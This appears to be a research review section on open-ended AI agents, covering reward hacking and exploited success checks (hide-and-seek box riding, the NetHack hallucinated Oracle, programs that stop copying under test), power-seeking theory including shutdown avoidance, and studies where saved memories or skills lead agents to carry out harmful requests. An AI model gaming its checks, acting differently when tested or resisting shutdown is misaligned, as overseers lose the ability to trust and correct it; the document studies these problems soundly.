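The definition counts any loss, however small, so an assistant with no systematic effect could appear to disempower the bystander in about half the layouts by chance. This makes most of these percentages hard to interpret on their own, but the 96 per cent is much too high to be explained by chance.

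The comparison between columns is more informative, because both assistants had the same worlds and actions. The differences in the first two rows could be due to chance, but those in the last two are statistically clear. When the assistants were powerful, the one with the objective based on options harmed the bystander less often than the one with the objective based on a goal.

Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-directed assistant froze the bystander because it treated the bystander's movements as interference. The other assistant had less to gain from freezing the bystander, because it calculated the user's empowerment on the assumption that the bystander would move at random. If this is right, some of the difference between the assistants came from how the designers modelled the bystander, and a different model might have changed the result.

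The assistant could also harm the bystander without directly interfering. In one layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner by a box, and the assistant left the box there because moving it wouldn't have helped the user. In another, an assistant that could only push boxes ended up standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode.

The experiment shows that an agent can take options away from others without collecting anything. It doesn't show how an agent would treat others while maximising its own empowerment, because these assistants were maximising someone else's.

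Yang and colleagues also tried adding the bystander's empowerment to the assistant's objective. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent and had no significant effect in the rest, but the user earned significantly less reward.

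## Exploited physics, rewards and success checks

The robots that scored highly for tiny movements exploited a flaw in their reward. Agents can also exploit flaws in a world's physics or in the test used to check their success. *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, separates flawed rewards from flawed worlds according to which one the designers would have to repair. Success checks need a separate category here because a mistake in one can add a false skill to an agent's repertoire.

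The categories overlap, because designers can often stop the same exploit in more than one place.

### Physics: riding boxes and leaving the arena

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in a simulated arena with movable boxes and ramps. Each game lasts 240 steps. For the first 96, the seekers can't move and nobody scores, which gives the hiders time to prepare. At every later step, each hider gets +1 if the whole team is out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. Seekers get the opposite reward. Agents can grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it.

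This is a task reward, and agents earn nothing for handling objects. Each team's task gets harder whenever the other team finds a better strategy, which creates the curriculum. The agents went through six stages.

| Games played | New strategy |
|---|---|
| Start | Hiders run away and seekers chase them |
| 25 million | Hiders build forts from boxes and lock them |
| 100 million | Seekers use ramps to climb into the forts |
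| 110 million | Hiders drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there |
| 380 million | Seekers ride boxes to the forts |
| 458 million | Hiders lock the boxes too |

The last figure comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*.

To ride a box, a seeker drags it to one of the locked ramps, climbs the ramp and steps onto the box. It then grabs the box and moves. The simulator lets agents push themselves along even when they aren't touching the ground, and a grabbed object moves with the agent, so the seeker slides across the arena on the box and jumps into the fort.

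Baker and colleagues had expected the fourth stage to be the last. They tracked how far objects moved and how many the agents locked, but box riding showed up only as a slight rise in box movement, so it would have been hard to tell what the seekers were doing without watching the games.

The hiders, rather than the designers, responded to this exploit by learning to lock every box before building a shelter. This was only a partial defence. Teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock all the boxes, and the hiders' reward kept falling even after they discovered the defence.

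The designers did fix another flaw, which was that the first version of the arena had no edge. A hider could use its head start to pick up a wall or box and run away indefinitely, keeping the object between itself and the seekers. *AI Finds A Way* says the hiders then always won, but Packt Hub's summary of OpenAI's findings says this happened only in rare cases. The designers added walls and a penalty of −10 for going too far outside an 18-metre square. If the penalty applies at every step outside, it is ten times as large as the reward for staying hidden.

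The agents also exploited flaws in how the walls were simulated. Hiders found that pushing a ramp into a corner at the right angle sent it through the wall, so the seekers could no longer use it. Seekers found that running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle launched them into the air. OpenAI, where the team worked, says that agents quite often find such unintended uses of a world.

A penalty that doesn't address the cause may only slow an unwanted strategy. In a variant of the game, seekers collected food and hiders had to protect it. Baker and colleagues expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders pushed the immobile seekers into a corner and boxed them in. This is a borderline exploit because it relies more on a gap in the rules than on faulty physics.

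The hiders also lost points for going near the outer walls, a penalty meant to keep them close to the food. Without it, they learned to trap the seekers after about 35 billion training samples. When the penalty applied only after the preparation phase, this took 70 billion. When it applied throughout, this took 140 billion, and the hiders stayed near the middle and used a long box to push the seekers away.

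### Walking without feet

Evolution experiments have produced similar surprises. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a 2018 collection of anecdotes that *AI Finds A Way* continues, describes the use of an algorithm called MAP-Elites to find gaits for a six-legged robot. The algorithm keeps an archive with slots for different gaits, defined by how much of the time each foot touches the ground, and searches for a good gait for each slot. One slot was for gaits in which the feet never touch the ground, which sounds impossible for a walking robot. MAP-Elites found one in which the robot flipped upside down and moved quickly with its feet in the air.

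*AI Finds A Way* describes a later experiment with a simulated humanoid. Such experiments normally end an attempt when the robot's torso drops too low. The researchers removed this rule to see which gaits would appear, and the humanoid immediately fell over and slid along using its hips, with its feet almost never touching the ground. This isn't really an exploit, because the researchers had deliberately removed the rule against it.

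Both archives are repertoire objectives because they reward having many different gaits. They also direct the search towards combinations that the designers thought were impossible. Rewarding only speed would not specifically encourage walking without feet.

### Rewards: points and novelty

Agents can exploit an ordinary task reward by repeating an action that earns points. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, players score by hitting targets along the course. An agent trained to maximise the score found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and circled there without finishing the race. Its boat caught fire and hit other boats, but it scored about 20 per cent more than human players.

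Agents also exploited the score in NetHack, a dungeon game with procedurally generated levels. The player must fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and return to the surface, but this happens so rarely that researchers usually train agents on the game's score. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters, which also left them with a narrow range of skills.

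A reward for novelty should discourage such repetition, but it has a different weakness. *AI Finds A Way* includes an account by Whidden, who trained an agent to play Pokémon Red, a game in which the player travels between towns and collects creatures. Whidden's program stored a small copy of each new screen and rewarded the agent whenever the current screen differed enough from all the stored ones.

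The agent left the first building, then got stuck in a part of the starting town with animated water and flowers and people walking about. If a view contains ten such elements and each can appear in four ways, the agent can see 4¹⁰ different screens, or about a million, without going anywhere. Whidden increased how much a screen had to differ from earlier ones to earn a reward, so that the animations no longer counted, and the agent began to explore the rest of the map.

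Researchers call this the *noisy TV problem*, after a television that shows random images. It also affects agents that earn reward when they fail to predict what they will see next, a reward meant to draw them towards things they haven't yet learned. If a screen shows 0 or 1 at random, the best prediction is ½, and the squared error is ¼ however long the agent watches. The agent can therefore keep earning reward from the television long after an ordinary room has become predictable and stopped providing any.

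Empowerment avoids this problem because the agent's choice of skill doesn't affect the random images, so they add no bits to the agent's empowerment. But it can still reward the agent for learning useless forms of control.

Designers can reduce both problems by restricting what counts as different, but they then have to decide which differences matter. Baker and colleagues trained other agents in the hide-and-seek arena to seek rarely visited states. When only the positions of the boxes counted, the agents travelled widely and moved boxes often. When rotation and speed counted too, they moved boxes much less, probably because small changes were enough to produce a new state.

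### Success checks: hallucinating the goal

NetHack also provides a well-documented case of an agent passing a test without doing the task. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) had the language model Llama 2 compare pairs of messages from the game, such as "The door opens." They used its preferences to train a reward function, which gives less reward when a message recurs in the same episode. They then trained agents on this reward combined with one for a specific task.

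One task was to find the Oracle, a character who lives several levels down. Earlier methods had made no real progress on it without human demonstrations. The agents succeeded in about 30 per cent of episodes, or 40 per cent according to *AI Finds A Way*. But Klissarov and colleagues found that the agents almost never went below the first level.

An agent would survive for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen. It killed the mold and ate the corpse. A hallucinating player sees each monster as a randomly changing character. The agent then stayed near a monster without attacking it until the monster looked like the Oracle. The success check relied on appearance, so it counted the task as complete.

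The flaw was therefore in the test supplied with the game environment, not in the reward learned from Llama 2. But the learned reward helped the agent exploit the flaw by encouraging the survival skills that the trick required. Agents trained on the task reward alone never discovered the trick, and those with a standard novelty bonus learned nothing useful on this task either. Klissarov and colleagues call the result "misalignment by composition" because the two rewards together produced a behaviour that neither produced alone.

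They also reworded the instructions to Llama 2 without really changing their meaning, and the resulting agents went down into the dungeon to look for the Oracle. When they changed the test to count success only if the agent was not hallucinating, agents still did well, though they succeeded less often. The second change is the more reliable fix because it removes the false success, while the first only happened to lead training elsewhere.

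The crafting-table glitch in Minecraft also caused a false positive in a success check. If a player clicks an item in the recipe book and closes the inventory before the game has filled the crafting grid, an unusable copy of the item can appear in the inventory. VPT's reward was based on the inventory, so the unusable table counted toward it, but the agent needed a real table to make a pickaxe.

The agent learned this trick when reinforcement learning began from the network trained on all kinds of human play, but not when it began from a network that had also specialised in the first few minutes of the game, when players regularly make real tables. The researchers think the second agent could already craft well enough to reach later rewards, which a false table would have prevented it from getting. Both runs had the same flaw, so the agent's existing skills seem to have made the difference.

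A check can also fail because the agent behaves differently while being tested. In another case from the digital-evolution collection, researchers studying small programs that copy themselves and mutate wanted to block mutations that sped up copying. They tested every mutant in isolation and discarded those that copied faster than their parents. Copying rates rose anyway, because the programs had evolved to stop copying when they received the test's inputs and to copy quickly elsewhere.

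### Tests written by a language model

People wrote the tests in the cases so far, but *CODE-SHARP* (Bornemann, Amadori and Cully, 2026) uses a language model to write them. The model reads a world's source code and invents skills, each a short Python program that defines when the skill has succeeded. A neural network then learns the skills through reinforcement learning. One of the worlds is Craftax-Classic, a fast version of Crafter.

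Each program also has an ordered list of start conditions. If one isn't met, the program names an earlier skill to use first. The example for making a stone pickaxe looks like this:

| Start condition | Skill to use if it isn't met |
|---|---|
| Has wood | Mine wood |
| Has stone | Mine stone |
| Is near a crafting table | Make a crafting table |

The success condition is having a stone pickaxe. At every step, the system checks the list from the top. If the agent has wood but no stone, the system switches to the skill for mining stone, which may itself require a wooden pickaxe. It continues until it reaches a skill whose start conditions are all met. The network receives the name of that skill and a reward for completing it, so it usually has to learn only the last step of a new skill.

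Bornemann and colleagues removed all mention of Crafter's 22 achievements from what the model read, so no outside list determined the goals. Their system therefore has a repertoire objective in the sense used here, although each skill still has its own success test. After training, the agents completed the 22 achievements in 67 per cent of attempts on average. ELLM and OMNI, two earlier systems in which a language model proposes goals, averaged 40 and 39 per cent.

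In each round, the language model proposes ten new skills, and another call to the model turns them into code. A judge, also a language model, selects up to two that appear correct, feasible and new. If the code doesn't run, the model gets three chances to fix it. Then a copy of the agent practises the new skills along with the old ones, and a skill enters the archive only if its success rate rises by more than 5 percentage points. Later, the system tests revisions of weaker skills and keeps the revisions that succeed more often.

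The practice stage can reject a test that the agent passes every time from the start, because its success rate can't rise. But it measures success using the program's own condition, so a skill with the wrong condition can pass if the agent needs some practice to satisfy it. Only the judge can notice that the code doesn't match the skill's name.

To measure how many accepted skills had faulty success conditions, Bornemann and colleagues wrote a correct condition for each skill. They then ran a trained agent for at least 150 episodes per skill and compared how often the original and correct conditions were met. In Craftax-Classic, 9.6 per cent of the accepted skills had a faulty condition, while two other worlds had none.

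All the faulty conditions were for killing monsters. They counted a monster as dead once it had disappeared. The game also removes monsters that are out of the agent's view, so an agent could pass the test by walking away from a zombie. Voyager's checker had a similar weakness, since it accepted rotten flesh in the inventory as proof of a kill.

The audit found that the faulty and correct conditions gave different success rates, so agents did pass some tests without killing anything. This doesn't show that they had learned to do so, since they might have lost sight of monsters by accident.

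CODE-SHARP's agents made iron pickaxes in 95 per cent of attempts, which ELLM's and OMNI's never did, but killed zombies in only 14 per cent, against 97 per cent for ELLM's and 86 per cent for OMNI's. This fits the idea that the faulty tests affected learning. However, CODE-SHARP's agents also never woke up safely from sleep, which ELLM's did in 85 per cent of attempts, and the audit found no faulty tests for sleeping, so they may simply have learned less about survival.

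In a larger version of the world, the game keeps a count of monsters killed that programs can read. Agents there killed eight dungeon monsters in 79 per cent of attempts at one set of tasks, but they had trained for 20 times as long and couldn't run out of health, so the better result can't be credited to better success checks. A check based on the kill count would at least remove the reward for walking away.

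In a simulated kitchen, 4.6 per cent of the accepted skills were exact copies of others. Their descriptions listed different prerequisites that weren't in the code, which may have misled the judge.

*AI Finds A Way* describes a more extreme version of this in ACES, a system in which one language model writes programming puzzles and another labels the skills each puzzle requires. The aim is to fill an archive with puzzles for every combination of ten skills. In a test starting from only three puzzles, the first model began adding comments that listed skills such as string manipulation as required, although the code was simple and used none of them. The second model included these skills in its labels. Most of the archive filled up, so the system appeared to have produced a wide variety of puzzles. The researchers fixed this by showing the labelling model only the code.

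### Whether seeking a repertoire makes exploits likelier

An agent that seeks many skills tries more kinds of behaviour, so it has more chances to find a flaw. If it also writes its own tests, each new skill may add a faulty test. Designers can check Crafter's 22 achievements once, but an archive of 90 skills would contain eight or nine faulty tests at the rate found in Craftax-Classic. That rate may not apply elsewhere, since all the errors in Craftax-Classic came from one misunderstanding about monsters.

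Agents rewarded for completing tasks exploit flaws too, including the hide-and-seek players, the boat and the XLand agent that scored by dropping a sphere in "Stop rolling". An agent rewarded only for new skills also has less to gain from repeating one trick.

CODE-SHARP's reward limits how much an agent can gain by exploiting a faulty success test. The reward for completing a skill is 1/ρ, up to a maximum of 10, where ρ is the skill's current success rate. A skill that succeeds 20 per cent of the time gives 5 points per success, or 1 point per attempt on average. If the agent finds a trick that always works, it has an advantage only until the system updates the success rate. The reward then falls to 1 point per success, so the average returns to 1 point per attempt. The agent also can't keep choosing the skill with the faulty test, because the system decides which skill it practises.

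However, rewarding only new successes protects against a flaw only if the flaw keeps producing the same false success. Suppose an agent exploits a flaw at each of 100 steps. A reward that counts every success gives it 100 points, whether the false successes are identical or all different. A reward that counts only new successes gives 1 point if they are identical and still gives 100 if they are all different. The lagoon in CoastRunners is like the first case. The animated flowers and the false comments in ACES are like the second, and they raised the score because the objective rewarded variety.

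A repertoire objective probably affects which flaws an agent exploits more than whether it exploits any. It reduces the reward for repeating a trick, but leaves the agent vulnerable to anything that produces endless apparent variety.

An agent's ability can also increase or reduce exploitation. Motif's agents could exploit the Oracle test because they survived long enough to find a yellow mold, while weaker agents never got that far. In Minecraft, the agent that was better at crafting avoided the false table because it had more to gain from a real one. Greater ability should lead to more exploits when the intended task remains out of reach, and to fewer when that task becomes the better way to earn reward.

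A more varied world can also lead to more exploits without any change in the reward. The hide-and-seek agents learned to ride boxes only when they trained in arenas with randomly placed walls. Without those walls, they reached four stages at most.

None of these studies compares how often agents exploit flaws under a repertoire objective and under a task reward in the same world. Baker and colleagues came closest by training novelty-seeking agents in the hide-and-seek arena. They describe no exploits by those agents, but they measured only movement and started the agents and objects in one quarter of the arena. Collections of anecdotes can't supply the rates either, because people contribute surprising cases and leave out agents that behaved as expected.

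A fair comparison would need a world with both kinds of flaw. The task-rewarded agents would look worse in a world that contained only tricks they could repeat for the same result, and the repertoire-seekers would look worse in one that contained only sources of false variety.

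## How far the evidence carries beyond these worlds

Even a fair comparison of exploits inside one game would not show what the same agents would do elsewhere. This is a question of *external validity*, or how far a finding holds outside the setting that produced it. Games differ from the rest of the world in several ways, and researchers could test most of these differences one at a time.

### Six differences that could mislead

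The table lists six features of the studies and how each one probably affects what an observer sees. These are judgements based on how the agents work, because hardly anyone has measured the effects.

| Feature of the studies | Stockpiling | Exploits | Narrowness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designers' rules | Hide or exaggerate | Mostly hide | Exaggerate |
| Resets and short episodes | Hide | Mostly exaggerate | Exaggerate |
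| Resources without owners | Exaggerate | Little effect | Exaggerate |
| Few or no people to harm | Hide the harm | Exaggerate the number, hide the harm | Exaggerate |
| Weaker models | Unclear | Hide or exaggerate | Exaggerate |
| Illustrations chosen by authors | Hide | Exaggerate | Hide |

Designers' rules can encourage a behaviour or limit it. OpenKAGE's agents were told to stock up, while VPT's reward for collecting logs stopped at eight. An agent banned from building shows a narrower range of behaviour than its model might otherwise produce. Designers also fix flaws as they find them, so the final agents have fewer exploits available. OpenAI's team, for example, fenced the hide-and-seek arena. Repeating a run with one rule removed would show how much that rule matters.

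Short episodes gave VPT's and XLand's agents little reason to build up reserves, and also discourage slow activities such as farming. Resets also make risky tricks less damaging, because an agent that fails loses at most the rest of one episode and can try again millions of times. Researchers could run the same agent in episodes of ten minutes, ten hours and ten days and compare the reserves it builds up.

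Nobody owns the trees in Minecraft, so an agent gives up only time when it gathers wood. Outside games, most useful things have an owner and a price, which discourages an agent from acquiring more than it needs. An agent would therefore probably gather less by legitimate means outside games than it does in them. The more worrying possibility is that it would take things without permission, which can't be tested in a game where nobody owns anything. A test would need a world with property and prices, and a record of what the agent took from others.

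In a single-player world, an agent can strip the landscape or repeat an exploit indefinitely because nobody complains, changes the rules or switches it off. Outside the game, people would stop many exploits early, but a single exploit could do real damage. The experiment with an assistant and a bystander is one of the few that measured harm to someone else.

Better models will probably have a broader range of skills. They could lead to more exploits or fewer, as the yellow mold in NetHack and the false crafting table in Minecraft showed. They might hoard less because they can estimate what they need, or more because they can acquire more. Rerunning old experiments with new models would help settle these questions.

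Authors tend to report surprising or impressive examples, such as a robot walking on its back, rather than ordinary ones, such as a chest of cobblestone. Publishing randomly chosen episodes with full inventories would largely remove this bias.

### What a few runs can miss

Some of the best-known results also come from very few runs. Voyager had three. If a behaviour occurs in 30 per cent of runs, the chance that three independent runs all miss it is:

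(1 − 0.3)³ = 0.34

We can also ask how common a behaviour could be if it never appears in n runs. The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the rate p at which seeing nothing would have only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs without the behaviour | Upper bound on its rate | Chance of missing it if the true rate is 30% | If the true rate is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
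| 3 | 63% | 34% | 86% |
| 10 | 26% | 3% | 60% |
| 30 | 10% | Almost 0 | 21% |
| 100 | 3% | Almost 0 | 0.6% |

Even if none of Voyager's three runs had included stockpiling, it could still occur in more than half of all runs. The actual evidence is weaker, because nobody published the quantities. If observers notice a behaviour only half the time, one that occurs in 30 per cent of runs would be recorded in 15 per cent, and the chance of it going unrecorded in all three runs would be 61 per cent.

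Testing one trained agent over many episodes doesn't show how often training produces a given habit. The empowered agents in Crafter played 640 test episodes, but they came from five training runs. For a habit that depends on how training happened to go, the sample size is five. If none of the five runs produces the habit, the upper bound on the share of runs that would is still 45 per cent.

Rare behaviour matters more when many people use an agent. Something that happens once in a thousand runs would probably not appear in a hundred, but ten thousand runs a day would produce about ten cases.

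### The mathematical case for keeping options open

Theory might help where experiments are too small. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gave instrumental convergence a mathematical form. The proofs assume only an agent that earns as much reward as possible. They don't depend on human-like drives, which critics had suggested people attribute to AI when they expect it to seek power.

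Suppose a corridor forks, with the left branch leading to one room and the right branch to two. The agent will stay forever in whichever room it picks. If the rooms are worth 1, 2 and 3 points per step, there are six ways to assign those values. The best room is on the right in four of them, so going right is optimal in two thirds of cases. With a thousand rooms on the right, going right would be optimal in 1,000 out of 1,001 cases.

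For any reward function, the theorems define "most" by counting how often each action is best across every way of swapping which states get which rewards.

Turner and colleagues also define the *power* of a state s as the average reward per step that an agent could secure from there if it didn't yet know its goal:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the highest total reward the agent can get starting from s, and E averages over possible reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for already being in s, because the agent can't affect it. If each room's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the room on the left has a power of 1/2 and the hall has 2/3. A hall with N rooms has N/(N + 1).

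One version of the result holds for every discount rate γ but requires a very symmetrical world. A broader version applies to agents that maximise their average reward over unlimited time. Such agents tend to move towards larger sets of lasting outcomes, so they tend to avoid being shut down, since being off is only one outcome. In Pac-Man, dying leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive keeps thousands of others reachable. Most reward functions in that world therefore favour survival, even if they are very different from the game's score.

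Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents with γ near 1 tend to accumulate resources, but the theorems don't establish that agents will stockpile. Their measure of power also suggests that the benefit of adding to a stockpile soon shrinks. If an agent can finish with any number of its logs, and each final number has its own random reward, then one log gives a power of 0.67, seven give 0.89 and fifteen give 0.94. Even a small penalty for gathering would outweigh the gain from the last eight.

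Seeking power isn't always optimal either. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 thesis, gives a counterexample in which one state has a power of 3/4 and another 2/3, yet moving towards the more powerful one is optimal for only a third of reward functions. A simple layout with the same values has a roundabout route to a hub connected to three final places, and a direct route to two of those places. If only the final places carry reward, the agent should visit the hub only when the best place can't be reached by the direct route.

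A more basic objection is that designers don't choose rewards at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that people usually try to specify a good reward, so weighting every permutation equally doesn't give the probability that a real system will seek power. They also accept that learned policies are rarely optimal and that in most real tasks the agent can't see the whole world. They expect their main conclusions to hold more broadly, but the theorems cover only optimal policies in finite, fully visible worlds.

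None of the agents described here meets those assumptions. They see only part of their world and play far from optimally, and their episodes end whatever they do. Many also discount later rewards heavily. In the extreme case, an agent that looks only one step ahead gains no advantage from the larger set of rooms. Voyager doesn't maximise a reward as it plays, so the theorems don't apply to it directly. Rewards for new skills don't fit the theorems well either, because they depend on the agent's past actions as well as its present state.

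Some agents still match the simplest prediction, such as the empowered agents in Crafter, which learned to survive without a reward for it. Turner and colleagues note that staying alive in Atari games helps both agents that try to finish the game and agents that seek novelty. Under the theory, task-rewarded agents therefore also have a reason to keep their options open, so seeing an agent do so isn't evidence that it has a repertoire objective.

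### Skills carried into unfamiliar games

*SIMA 2* is a better test of whether skills learned in games work elsewhere. Google DeepMind's SIMA Team (2025) trained a small Gemini model on recordings of people playing several games, then improved it with reinforcement learning. The agent sees the screen and operates a keyboard and mouse, whereas Voyager uses ready-made commands.

The team tested the agent in Minecraft, which was not among its training games, on 50 kinds of fighting, harvesting and crafting task. It completed tasks of 26 kinds, compared with two for its predecessor. People who had never played Minecraft succeeded about 19 per cent of the time on their first attempts at a sample of these tasks.

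Gemini's training data presumably included a great deal about Minecraft, so ASKA, a Viking survival game first released in 2024, is a stricter test. In ASKA, SIMA 2 found campfires and navigated unfamiliar menus. General knowledge alone does not explain its skills, since ordinary Gemini models succeeded in only 3 to 7 per cent of tasks even in the worlds used to train SIMA 2.

The agent could also improve without new human examples. One Gemini model proposed tasks, the agent attempted them, and another Gemini model scored videos of the attempts from 0 to 100, with 50 counting as success. The agent initially passed fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of ASKA tasks. After training on its own scored attempts, it passed them all, and its average score exceeded that of experienced players.

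The same model scored the agent during training and in the final evaluation, so the agent may partly have learned to do whatever that model scores highly. A separate test is more convincing. After practising tasks that Gemini chose, the agent followed human instructions through ASKA's sequence of tools and buildings, and built a shelter within an hour. The original agent didn't get that far.

The SIMA Team also used Genie 3, a model that generates interactive scenes from text or images. The agent practised in realistic city scenes and then did better on most tasks in natural landscapes. This improvement shows that a skill carried over to new surroundings, but the tasks mainly involved finding and reaching things, so it isn't evidence that the agent had a broad range of skills.

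This is good evidence that competence can carry over, but it reveals little about stockpiling. Under the scoring instructions, the agent loses points for unnecessary actions, and it fails some tests if it keeps acting after it has finished. An agent that went on picking berries would lose points, so its designers had largely ruled out stockpiling.

### An agent that sets its own programming tasks

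In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) studied a self-directed agent outside games. The agent ran on Qwen3-4B, a small language model, and had a folder of files, the ability to run code and a file for long-term notes. Before each run it chose a task, and afterwards it could record what it had learned. Its instructions encouraged it to be curious.

When left alone, the agent wrote a calculator, a password generator, a temperature converter, a palindrome checker and several programs for recognising prime, square or perfect numbers. Nachkov and colleagues attribute these standard programming exercises to the model's training data. The agent also got stuck rereading the same files, and repeated tasks when it had not recorded that it had finished them. Recording each task with its action and outcome produced the most variety.

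This study bears on whether Voyager would have stayed narrow without its ban on building. The designers of this study's agent imposed no such ban, and it still stayed close to familiar tasks. The evidence is weak, since the study gives no counts and its model is far behind those of 2026, but it suggests that removing a designer's restrictions won't necessarily produce a broad repertoire.

### When stored experience makes an agent less safe

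Researchers call agents *self-evolving* when they improve by saving memories, tools or skills. Many of these agents do ordinary computer work and keep a store much like Voyager's library. Several studies have found that such stores can make agents less safe.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, let a coding agent solve software problems for three rounds and save the strategies it found. They then asked it to write harmful programs. The agent refused 99.4 per cent of the requests without the saved strategies and 54.4 per cent with them. The share it completed rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent. Telling the agent to treat the strategies only as references raised refusals to 66.9 per cent.

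Memory also led to something close to an exploit. In a simulated customer-service job, an agent received a high rating after granting one unreasonable refund, then began to favour refunds. Its safety on test questions collapsed around round 60 of 100. Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 cases with misleading histories of this kind. Leading models often chose the action with the best past ratings even when it went against the customer's or company's interests, but never did so without the memories. Because the researchers wrote the histories themselves, the results show how easily memories can mislead a model, but not how often this would happen in normal use.

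Another of their experiments is closer to a skill library. An agent first made a tool for a harmless job, such as unpacking an archive, and then faced a similar job with a hidden security risk. Across eight models and 25 pairs of jobs, the second job went wrong in 65.5 per cent of cases. The tool was unsafe in 34.5 per cent of all cases, and the agent used a sound tool unsafely in 31 per cent. We can't tell how much of this came from reuse, since a model writing fresh code might make the same mistakes.

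In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether harmless experience alone could cause harm. Their agents saved methods from ordinary web and household tasks, then received harmful requests. The share of harmful requests they carried out rose for all seven models on all three sets of tests.

Longer prompts can affect a model regardless of their content, so the researchers also replaced the experience with extra instructions of the same length. The table shows the percentage of harmful web requests each model carried out.

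| Model | No experience | With experience | Longer instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

The content of the experience therefore caused most of the increase. Zhao and colleagues explain that the experience consisted of ways to get things done, with no examples of when to stop. Part of the change was greater competence. In 39 per cent of the household cases where Claude became unsafe, the main reason was that experience had corrected formatting errors in its answers that had previously stopped it from completing the task.

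Adding memories of refusals reduced the harm but also made agents refuse harmless requests. The problem seems to come from a memory store that contains mostly successful actions. An agent with a task reward could build such a store as easily as one with a repertoire objective.

In a later experiment, *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) traced individual skills. They gave agents nine malicious tasks and nine related harmless ones, followed by three harmless tasks in a new session. Only the skill library carried over between tasks. In one example, a user asks for a script that sends private settings files to an outside address and wants it saved as the team's standard. Later, someone asks for the standard scripts, and the agent installs the leaking script again.

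All 21 combinations of agent and learning method saved unsafe skills, 19 retrieved them in the new session and 15 then caused harm. On average, harm occurred in 13.1 per cent of the final tasks. When the researchers replaced the malicious tasks with harmless ones, this fell to 1.5 per cent.

That low figure is consistent with Zhao and colleagues' findings, because the final requests in those tests were harmless. Harmless experience made agents more willing to obey harmful requests, but it seldom made them do harm unprompted. All 21 combinations used the same language model, so the rates could differ for other models. *MemEvoBench* (2026) extends this kind of testing to memories that mix correct and misleading content, and covers 36 types of risk in seven domains.

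### Whether open-ended agents need their own safety methods

*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) argued that open-ended systems have their own safety problems, because the creativity that makes them useful also makes them hard to control. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025) develops this argument from a formal definition.

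Let L(t, u) be the expected error of an observer who stops watching at time t and predicts what the system will produce at time u. A system is open-ended if it meets two conditions:

- Novelty: for any later time u, there is a still later time v at which L(t, v) > L(t, u).
- Learnability: an observer who watches until a later time s predicts better, so L(s, v) < L(t, v) for any v after s.

The first condition means that no one testing the system at time t can anticipate everything it will produce. Sheth and colleagues conclude that a safety certificate can expire, and that oversight must continue and adapt. The refund agent, for example, would have passed a test at round 50.

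The definition doesn't imply that the new products will be dangerous. An agent could keep inventing unfamiliar house designs forever without hurting anyone. The second condition is also encouraging, because it means continued observation helps. Few existing agents meet the definition. The original POET, for example, eventually ran out of new challenges.

Sheth and colleagues reply that agents with lasting memories already have some of the same problems. They cite OpenClaw, an assistant that began deleting a user's emails after losing an instruction to ask first, though that failure came from forgetting rather than from inventing something new.

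Supporters of open-endedness often agree that it needs safety work. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) argues that researchers should pursue open-endedness and safety together, because the right safeguards may depend on how the system works. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) emphasises the benefits, arguing that varied training makes agents more resilient to unfamiliar tasks. XLand and SIMA 2 support that claim, but the memory experiments show that an agent can become more capable and less safe at the same time.

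People can read many skill libraries, which is a more specific reason for optimism. Voyager stores its skills as programs with descriptions, whereas a neural network like XLand's spreads its skills across millions of numbers. Readable code let CODE-SHARP's designers find its faulty success tests. It also let Mao and colleagues check separately whether an agent had saved an unsafe skill, retrieved it and acted on it.

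However, reading the library isn't enough to catch unsafe behaviour. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, nearly half of the failures with stored tools involved the agent using a sound tool unsafely. In Zhao and colleagues' study, every stored memory was harmless by itself. A reviewer can also mistake unsafe steps for legitimate ones.

Mao and colleagues therefore built a safeguard that removes risky steps from skills when an agent saves them and retires skills that lead to harm when reused. In tests on one agent, the rate of harm in the new session fell from 21.3 to 4.0 per cent, but the share of harmless tasks the agent completed also fell, from 53.3 to 40.7 per cent. Another version accepted a repaired skill only if it still worked on a set of harmless tasks. With that version, the agent completed 52.0 per cent of the harmless tasks, and the rate of harm was 5.3 per cent.
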